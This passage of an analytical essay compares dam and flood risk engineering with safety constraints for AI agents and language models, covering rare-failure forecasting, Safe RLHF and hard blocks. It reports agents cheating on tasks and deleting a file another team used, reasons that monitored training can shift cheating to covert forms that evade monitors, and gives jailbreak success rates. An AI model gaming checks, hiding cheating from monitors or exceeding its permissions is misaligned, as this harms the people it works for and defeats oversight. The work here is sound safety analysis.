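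They can do this because they measure how high the river rose in every year, including the years without an overflow. In *flood frequency analysis*, they take the highest flow of each year and fit a curve to these values. Extreme value theory suggests which curves to try, since the maximum of many similar quantities tends towards one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution:

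$$\mathbb{P}(X\le x)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ sets the typical size of the yearly flood and $\beta$ its spread. For long periods, the $T$-year flood is approximately $\mu+\beta\ln T$, so each tenfold increase in the period adds the same amount. A river with $\mu=500$ and $\beta=150$ cubic metres per second has a 100-year flood of about 1,190 cubic metres per second and a 1,000-year flood of about 1,540.

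But engineers with 80 years of data have to estimate $\mu$ and $\beta$. With the standard maximum-likelihood method, 95% of such records would give an estimate of the 1,000-year flood between about 1,350 and 1,730. An estimate of 1,350 is only 12% too low, but a dam built to pass no more than that would overflow about once in 280 years instead of once in 1,000.

The larger danger is that the river's floods may not follow a Gumbel curve. The general family of extreme value distributions has a third parameter, the shape, which is zero for the Gumbel curve and positive if very large floods are more common. With the same $\mu$ and $\beta$ but a shape of 0.1, the 10-year flood would be only 5% higher, while the 1,000-year flood would be 30% higher, at almost 2,000. Eighty years of data is often too little to distinguish the two curves, and the margin of error from the Gumbel fit doesn't account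 for a nonzero shape.

Other rivers provide more data. Engineers can assume that the floods of a region follow the same curve apart from a scale factor, and fit it to all the records together. Ten rivers with 80 years each are worth less than 800 independent years, because the same storm often floods several of them. Old high-water marks and layers of flood sediment can also reveal floods from before anyone measured the flow. (The probable maximum flood relies on transplanted storms for a similar reason.)

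For droughts, engineers need whole sequences of inflows instead of single peaks. In 1962 Thomas and Fiering published a method for generating such sequences, known as *synthetic streamflow*. Its simplest yearly form is

$$Q_{t+1}=m+\rho\,(Q_t-m)+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the recorded inflow, $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive years, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation one. A computer can produce 10,000 years this way, with the dry years in combinations that never occurred on the real river. Engineers can then see how a reservoir would cope with many possible droughts instead of only the one on record.

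The extra simulated years add no information about the river. Suppose the mean inflow is 100 units a year with a standard deviation of 30, and a small reservoir fails in any year with less than 50. If inflows are normally distributed, it fails in 4.8% of years, and a simulation of 10,000 years would estimate this rate to within about half a percentage point. But if the mean and standard deviation come from an 80-year record with independent years, the true mean could easily be 93 or 107, which would make the true failure rate 7.6% or 2.9%. Simulating a million years would not reduce this error. Engineers can show its effect by drawing a different plausible mean for each simulated sequence, much as Vignola and colleagues draw random variants of their robot's model.

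### Making failures more common

Designers of learned policies can also use a simulator to get around the shortage of failures. With *importance sampling*, they make dangerous conditions more common and then correct for having done so. If $g(w)$ is the probability of condition $w$ in reality and $h(w)$ its probability in the altered simulator, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\mathbf 1_{\text{failure}}\,\frac{g(w)}{h(w)}\Big]$$

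so each failure counts in proportion to how likely its conditions really are. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car in one run out of 1,000, and the car hits one in ten of them. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If pedestrians step out in half of all simulated runs, 1,000 runs contain about 50 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000, again 1 in 10,000. The ordinary simulator would need about 500,000 runs to produce as many collisions.

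This saving in runs depends on knowing which conditions cause crashes. If low sun blinds the car's camera and causes one more crash in every 10,000 runs, the true failure probability is 2 in 10,000. The altered simulator does not make these crashes more common, so 1,000 runs will probably contain none. The designers would then report a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, half the true value, with a standard error of about 14%.

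*Splitting* breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Before a car hits an obstacle, it must come within 20 metres of it at a dangerous speed, then within 10, then within 5. If each of these four events, including the collision, has a probability of one in ten given the previous one, the failure probability is $0.1^4$, again 1 in 10,000. The simulator saves the state of each run that reaches the first step, starts many new runs from these states, and does the same at the next step. With 1,000 runs per step, the relative standard error is about 19% in the ideal case. Without splitting, the same precision would take roughly 280,000 complete runs. Splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and it doesn't help with failures that come without warning, such as a sudden loss of power.

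An *adversarial search* looks for conditions that make the policy fail. Yang and colleagues, for example, train a second policy to cause violations. Such a search is good at finding faults that engineers can repair, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck. The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds nothing, because its attempts are not random samples of the conditions the policy will face.

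### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues apply the hydrologists' method to language models. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before it answers billions. If none of the 1,000 produces a harmful answer, a yes-or-no count gives only the bound from the rule of three. But a model's answers are partly random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its *elicitation probability*. This probability is informative even when no harmful answer occurs, just as a river's height is informative in a year without a flood.

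They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They then assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, so that the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line. A regression on the ten highest scores in the test gives the line, and extending it gives the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$\ln\mathbb{P}(\psi>x)=b-kx\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_n=\frac{\ln n+b}{k}$$

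As with the river, each tenfold increase in $n$ adds the same amount. For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in $10^6$ at the threshold for the top 1% of queries and 1 in $10^4$ at the threshold for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. This gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the top 0.01% and 1 in 60 for the top 0.001%, which is the highest probability a developer should expect among 100,000 queries.

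In the main test, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which can be read directly from the model being tested. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

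| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is too large to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000. But 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, and 86% were when the test had 900 queries and the deployment 90,000, so a minority of forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

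The last row of the table measures a danger that can be high even when the highest probability for any single query is low. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 complete answers per query and checked them for useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. In a third test, they gave a model 100,000 different descriptions of its role and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many roles would lead it to choose the bad option were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve. They caution that a model's answers to such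 questions may not match its behavior in more open situations.

All of these forecasts rest on ten scores, whether the test had 100 queries or 1,000. Most estimates of rare events also rest on few observations. The worst 1% of 1,000 runs, for example, is only ten runs. Suppose nine of them have a total cost of 425 and the tenth has a cost of 575. The average of all ten is 100, but the other nine average 47. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being this costly, 37% of batches of 1,000 contain no such run, and 26% contain at least two. Fitting a curve to the ten worst runs makes better use of them but adds no evidence.

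### When the distribution changes

In a changing climate, more data can be misleading. If every flood on the invented river became 10% larger, the old 1,000-year flood would occur about once in 390 years. An estimate based mostly on floods from before the change would understate the danger. Using only the latest 30 years would make the estimate more relevant, but its standard error would rise by about 60%. Engineers can instead let $\mu$ and $\beta$ change over time, for example with temperature, but then they have to estimate the trend from the same few floods and assume it will continue.

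The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A self-driving car that matches today's drivers may therefore not match drivers ten years from now.

A learned policy's setting can change suddenly when its owners deploy it somewhere new. Suppose a delivery robot falls in 10% of runs on ice and never otherwise. It fails in 1 run out of 10,000 in a city with ice on one day in 1,000, and in 1 out of 200 in a city with ice on one day in 20. Designers can predict this increase before the move if they have recorded failures separately for each condition, but not if they have only the overall rate. Even separate records don't let them predict failures in conditions the robot has never encountered. Waymo's crash data, for example, include no appreciable snow, and its human benchmark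 excludes freeways.

Jones and colleagues did not test how such changes would affect their forecasts. The test and deployment queries always came from the same source and differed only in number. Real users may find new uses for a model. Unlike floods, which don't adapt to a higher dam, people who want dangerous instructions will change their queries once the old ones stop working.

Monitoring after deployment can reveal a change, but only slowly if it counts just failures. If a robot's failure probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the next failure comes after 1,000 runs on average, and a single failure could still be bad luck. Near misses are more informative if they become more common along with failures. An increase from 1% to 2% of runs would be clear within 2,000 runs, which would produce about 40 near misses instead of 20. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking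 the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use.

California's regulators acted on warnings of this kind in November 2026, when they barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo said the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of injuries or deaths would not have included them.

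## Choosing the form of a safety constraint for a learned policy

The amount of test data limits which safety claims engineers can check, but they also have to decide which claim they need. Reservoir engineers usually made this choice for practical reasons, most of which have counterparts for learned policies.

### Why reservoir engineers chose as they did

Engineers preferred formulations they could solve. Dynamic programming can add up average benefits one period at a time, and the linear decision rule turned chance constraints into a linear program. In *Optimal Operation of Multireservoir Systems*, a review of several decades of this work, Labadie (2004) judges the linear rule too simple for complex reservoir systems. Labadie also puts the practical limit of dynamic programming at about three connected reservoirs, because its table grows so fast with each added reservoir that larger systems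 needed more memory than computers then had.

The length of the record also affected the choice. A reservoir with a yearly reliability of 90% should fail about eight times in an 80-year record, which is enough for a rough check. The same record has less than a 1% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000-year flood. Engineers could therefore use chance constraints for water supply, but they designed spillways above towns for the probable maximum flood.

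The choice also depended on who bore the loss. Labadie observes that public agencies often have vague objectives and care most about avoiding difficulties and perceived failures, while private and semi-public power companies have strong financial reasons to optimise. A power company that loses revenue in a dry year can earn it back in a wet one, so average revenue is a sensible target. The manager at Lake Como could not make up for a flooded square with several years without floods.

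Finally, operators have to be willing to use the result. Labadie describes a persistent gap between published models and practice, and suggests several reasons for it. Operators distrust models presented as replacements for their judgement, and Labadie quotes a report that they "don't like being told what to do". They also find optimisation harder to follow than simulation. Many models handle risk poorly. Others calculate the best releases for a past sequence of inflows but give no rule for next year. One type of stochastic program produces a probability for each possible release, so the operator would have to choose the release at random, using those probabilities. Labadie recommends involving operators in the development and linking the optimisation to simulation models they already trust.

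Labadie also warns against treating the risk level in a chance-constrained model as the true risk. That level only sets how conservative the model is, so engineers have to simulate the resulting policy to find out how often it fails. Learned policies need the same check, since the robots that Chen and Paternain trained on whole runs failed to meet their 5% limit on most tasks.

### Questions to ask of a learned policy

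The form of a safety constraint depends on whether good runs can make up for a bad one. They can make up for wasted computing time, but not for the loss of a company's only customer database. Suppose each run of a policy earns $10 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the whole deployment. The policy will last 10,000 runs on average and earn about $100,000, even if its owner planned a million runs. The average reward per completed run is still $10, so it doesn't reflect the earnings lost when the deployment ends early.

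The next thing to find out is whether anything limits the damage. If a cost can never exceed $M$, a chance constraint also limits the mean:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\delta\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathbb{E}[C]\le(1-\delta)\,d+\delta M$$

With $d=25$, $\delta=1\%$ and $M=2{,}000$, the mean is at most about 45. Without a known $M$, the chance constraint does not limit the mean. Engineers may be able to impose a maximum, for example with an automatic switch to a backup system, and this can be easier than making failures rarer.

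If the constraint limits the probability of a failure, the engineers must be able to estimate probabilities as small as the limit. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 5% takes about 60 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. When that many runs are impractical, the engineers can restrict what the policy is able to do, or split the failure into several events that are each common enough to test.

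A limit that allows no exceptions also needs a safe action in every case the designers consider possible. Even when safe actions exist, they may not accomplish anything. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this as one possible reason the robots lost nearly all their reward under stricter limits, since the hazards may have been exactly where the robots had to work.

Engineers also need to say what the limit covers. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the owner plans a million runs. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of a failure allows 1,000 failures on average if it applies to each step, and 10 if it applies to each run. If it applies to the whole deployment, the chance of any failure must be at most 1 in 100,000. The limit may also have to hold during training if the policy trains on a working power plant instead of in a simulator.

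### Which limits convert into which

Engineers can sometimes convert their chosen safety constraint into another form, so they don't always need an algorithm designed for the original. Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint and prove several such conversions.

| Desired limit | Limit to enforce instead | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe steps | Average cost, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step | Equivalent |
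| Average total cost | Average cost at each step, at most the average budget left | Equivalent, with a catch |
| Probability of any unsafe step | Average number of unsafe steps | Stricter |
| Total cost in every run | Cost of each step, at most the budget left in that run | Equivalent |
| Same maximum at every step | Maximum that may vary from step to step | Special case |

The conversion for the total cost in every run uses the remaining budget $z_t$ that Sootla and colleagues add to the state. Since costs are never negative,

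$$\sum_t c_t\le d\;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\;c_t\le z_t\ \text{ for every } t$$

With a budget of 10 and successive costs of 3, 4 and 2, the remaining budget before each step is 10, 7 and 3, so each cost fits within it. One unit is left, so a further cost of 2 would exceed both the remaining budget and the total budget. A shield can check each action against the remaining budget if it knows the action's cost in advance.

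A limit on the average total cost of a run converts exactly into limits on each step only if each step's limit depends on the average cost the policy has incurred so far. Suppose a run has two steps and the total cost may average at most 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 in the first step, and another incurs it in the second. Fixed limits that permit both policies must be at least 1 for each step, so they also permit a policy with a total cost of 2. An algorithm that needs fixed limits therefore solves a different problem.

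CVaR is not among the seven forms. A limit on the total cost of every run implies the same limit on CVaR, which implies the same limit on the mean. The reverse holds only when the limit is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so the mean can be zero only if practically every run has zero cost. However, no finite number of test runs can show that the mean is exactly zero.

Wachi and colleagues recommend choosing the form according to how much safety the problem requires. They add that limits which must hold with certainty usually increase safety and reduce reward. In practice, software still influences the choice, as it did for reservoirs. Their survey lists more than twenty works on average total cost and only four on joint chance constraints, and the algorithms in popular software packages mostly limit either the average total cost or the total cost in every run.

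### A software agent with three limits

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software and expects a million runs a year. The agent can make minor errors, such as a change that fails a test and costs $5 of an engineer's time. It can cause a service outage, which costs the company $10,000 a minute. It can also permanently delete customer data, which would probably end the company.

A single weighted cost would be a poor choice. If a minor error counts as 1 and a permanent deletion as a million, an agent that averages 0.2 minor errors per run and makes one permanent deletion in a million runs has an average cost of 1.2, the same as an agent that averages 1.2 minor errors per run and makes no deletions. The company would be indifferent between them only if it valued its existence at a million minor errors, or $5 million, so it sets three separate limits.

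| Failure | Limit | Expected over a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor error | 0.2 per run on average | At most 200,000, costing $1 million |
| Outage | Probability of 1 in 100,000 per run | At most 10 |
| Permanent deletion | Hard block | None, if the block covers every route |

A mean limit suits the minor errors because they add up and the company bears them all. If the number of errors per run has a standard deviation of 1 and the runs are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of only 1,000, so it will be very close to its expected value. The company can also check the limit every day. A day's roughly 2,740 runs should produce about 550 errors, and more than 700 would clearly indicate that something has changed.

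The limit on outages sounds strict, but over a million independent runs it allows

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 99.995\%$$

as the probability of at least one outage. In about nine years out of ten, there would be between 5 and 15. If the company can always switch to a backup within 20 minutes, an outage costs at most $200,000, and the yearly average is at most $2 million. If a switch can take a day, one outage could cost $14.4 million, and the company needs a second limit on long outages.

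If the company instead wants a 90% chance of a year with no outage, the permitted probability of an outage falls to about one in 9.5 million per run. Demonstrating that would take about 28 million test runs without an outage, or 28 years of normal use.

Verifying even the original limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs if the company tests the whole system at once. However, the company releases every change to a few servers first, and an automatic check withdraws the change if those servers have problems, so it can test the agent and the check separately. If the agent makes a dangerous change in at most 1 run out of 1,000, and the check misses at most 1 dangerous change in 100, then a dangerous change gets past the check in at most 1 run out of 100,000. To verify these two limits, the agent must complete 3,000 clean runs and the check must catch all of 300 deliberately planted faults.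 If the company has 95% confidence in each limit, it can have at least 90% confidence that both hold.

This saving depends on the check catching the agent's own faults as reliably as it catches the planted ones. It may not, particularly if the agent trained with the check in place and learned which changes pass it.

No realistic test is long enough to show that the risk of permanent deletion is acceptably low. A 1% chance of losing the data within a year corresponds to one in 100 million per run, and showing that the risk is this low would take 300 million runs without data loss. The company therefore uses a shield that blocks each attempted deletion and moves the data to a holding area for 30 days.

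The block requires a holding area for the data. If the agent normally deletes 200 gigabytes a day, that area has to store six terabytes. Once it is full, the agent can no longer free any space, and a full disk may cause the outage that the second limit was supposed to prevent. The company therefore has to keep enough capacity empty, as a dam operator does before a wet season, or have a person ready to step in.

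The word "delete" is also too narrow. An agent can destroy a file by overwriting it with blanks, by encrypting it and losing the key, or by changing a setting so that backups expire. A list of forbidden commands is an uncertainty set, and it protects only against the cases somebody thought of. Denying the agent access to the backups is safer because the company doesn't have to list every way of destroying them.

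### Average harm in language models

Developers of language models have used the same forms of constraint. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, trains separate models for helpfulness and harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective as

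$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the predicted helpfulness and $c$ the predicted harm. This is a CMDP whose runs consist of a single step, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

The cost differs in an important way from a count of violations. The harm model learns from comparisons, using the formula

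$$\mathbb{P}(y_1\text{ judged more harmful than }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1-c_2)}}$$

A cost difference of 3 means that people would pick $y_1$ as the more harmful response 95% of the time, and a difference of 10 means 99.995%. The cost therefore measures how often people agree on which response is worse, not how much damage a response would do. The cost difference between a polite answer and a rude one could be the same as between a rude answer and instructions for a weapon.

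Costs can also be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the mean. If 99 responses have a cost of −10, the hundredth can have a cost of 990 and the mean will still be zero. Comparisons between responses do not alone determine where zero is, because adding the same number to every cost does not change which response is predicted to be more harmful. Safe RLHF therefore adds terms to the training loss that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

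Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test after training. They set some prompts aside, measure the cost of the trained model's responses to them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean:

$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;d$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, $m$ is the number of prompts, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure reports that it found no solution, and the developers can go back to the old model.

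In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. This result rules out failure rates above about 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, which is just enough to show that the procedure stays within the permitted rate. In a separate comparison with five increasingly strict limits and only one training run per limit, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

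The guarantee limits only the mean cost, so it allows many harmful responses. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10, 90% confidence, and a limit of zero, a model passes if its measured mean cost is −0.2. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about 49% of the responses have costs above zero. The trained models did far better than the test required, with 97 to 99% of their responses below zero. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in training, and warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

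### Constraints on the worst responses

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ be the costs at quantile $q$ for the reference model and the new one. The new model has to satisfy

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

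The weight $w$ determines how much each quantile of the distribution counts. It can be equal across all quantiles, or placed entirely on the highest ones to target CVaR.

The formula counts improvements but ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose $\kappa=10$ and all quantiles have equal weight. A model whose costs fall by 20 in the lowest 90% of the distribution and rise by 1,000 in the highest 10% scores 18 and passes, although its mean cost rises by 82. The guarantee therefore holds only if no quantile gets worse, a condition the paper states. According to the paper, such deteriorations should approach zero by the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

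The experiments used a language model with three billion parameters and a harm model to evaluate the responses. The last column is the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Training method | Safe responses | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | Under 1 point |
| Safe RLHF (mean cost) | 93% | Under 1 point |
| All quantiles equally | 92% | 5 points |
| One quantile (value at risk) | 88% | 10 points |
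| Highest quantiles (CVaR) | 97% | Under 1 point |

The CVaR version gave unsafe responses less than half as often as Safe RLHF but was less helpful. Its average cost was higher, so a developer who compared only the averages would have chosen Safe RLHF, which had the worse tail. The version based on a single quantile did worst of the constrained models and varied most between training runs.

Even a 3% rate of unsafe responses would mean 30,000 in a million, though prompts designed to provoke harm are much rarer in ordinary use. That number may be what the developer needs for rude or biased answers. For weapon instructions, one response could be too many, and a separate filter on such requests is closer to the agent's hard block. Refusing to answer is safe in most of those cases, but it can do harm, since a nurse asking about a dangerous dose may need the answer.

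Developers also need to decide whether "worst" means the worst responses to each prompt or the worst responses overall. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that takes the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 leads to a dangerous response half the time, with a cost of 1,000, and all other responses have a cost of zero. The mean cost is 0.5. Taking the average cost of the worst tenth of responses to each prompt, then averaging across prompts, gives 1, while the worst tenth of all responses averages 5. A tail limit for each prompt therefore gives a few very dangerous prompts much less weight than a tail limit over all responses.

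### What a cheating rate leaves out

Companies that deploy models often have only a misbehaviour rate to go by. For example, the security company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. This rate ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

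These differences are large enough to matter, but the rate measures only how often an agent cheats. Cheating includes both tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This counts as one run with cheating, just like a trick that only improves a test score. An agent that destroys files in 0.8% of runs could do more damage than one that skips a test in 8%.

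The average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, with a rate of 8.0%, could have cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in all runs of two scenarios and none of the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembled those two scenarios should expect cheating nearly every time.

A limit on the chance that each attempt succeeds gives much less protection than the same limit on each attacker, because an attacker can try many times. In Gray Swan's tests of misuse safeguards, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95% chance with Neon.

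Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning for higher-stakes settings. This is plausible because the same habits may carry over, but the argument doesn't include a measure of severity, and an agent could behave better or worse when more is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that the consequences could grow with a model's abilities even if the rate stays the same. A company could therefore comply with a limit on the rate for years while the expected damage rises.

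### Where the comparison with dams breaks down

A policy trained against a cost function can find any behaviour that the function fails to count, a risk that has no equivalent in rainfall. The US standards agency NIST, for example, found agents that cheated on test tasks by looking up information they would not have had in the real situation. Suppose an agent cheats openly in 1% of runs and covertly in 0.1%, and a monitor catches 99% of the open cheating and 10% of the covert cheating. Training that penalises detected cheating could eliminate open cheating but raise covert cheating to 1% of runs. The measured rate of cheating would fall from 1% to 0.1%, while the true rate would fall only from 1.1% to 1%.

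Badly chosen objectives also lead to bad policies in reservoir programs. When Hashimoto and colleagues counted every shortage equally, their program left farmers with almost no water in bad years. But the engineers could see this in the releases. An agent with thousands of possible actions has many more ways to satisfy the formula without doing what its designers intended, and they are harder to spot.

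A learned policy changes the conditions it will meet later, whereas a reservoir's operating rule does not affect the rain. For example, if a software agent causes errors in 1% of runs on clean code and 3% of runs on code it has edited for months, tests on clean code will understate its eventual error rate.

The full reservoir at Eupen lasts for months without inflow, so its operator also has time to notice a mistake and correct it. An agent that takes one action per second will have taken 3,600 actions by the time somebody notices a mistake an hour later. Most reservoir models only gave advice, and an operator could ignore a recommended release that seemed absurd, so crude constraints were more tolerable than they would be for a policy that acts directly. A dam also has a spillway, which passes excess water without anyone having to decide to release it. A learned policy has a comparable safeguard,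 such as backups or an automatic shutdown, only if its designers build one.

Designers of learned policies have some advantages over dam engineers. A software agent can usually stop and wait for a person, whereas a reservoir operator can't stop the river flowing in. Designers can also run 300,000 tests in a sandbox, which lets them check some probabilities that dam engineers could only extrapolate.

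Those test runs are less informative if one fault can affect all of them. A company may run thousands of copies of the same policy, and an update to a tool they all use could make them fail on the same day. The software agent could still average ten outages a year, but with none in 99 years out of 100 and a thousand in the other. A limit on the mean or on the probability per run would not distinguish this pattern from one of about ten outages every year. A large drought can similarly affect many of a company's reservoirs at once if they are in the same region. The owner of a software agent can reduce the danger by updating a few copies at a time, so that a shared fault shows up before it reaches the rest.
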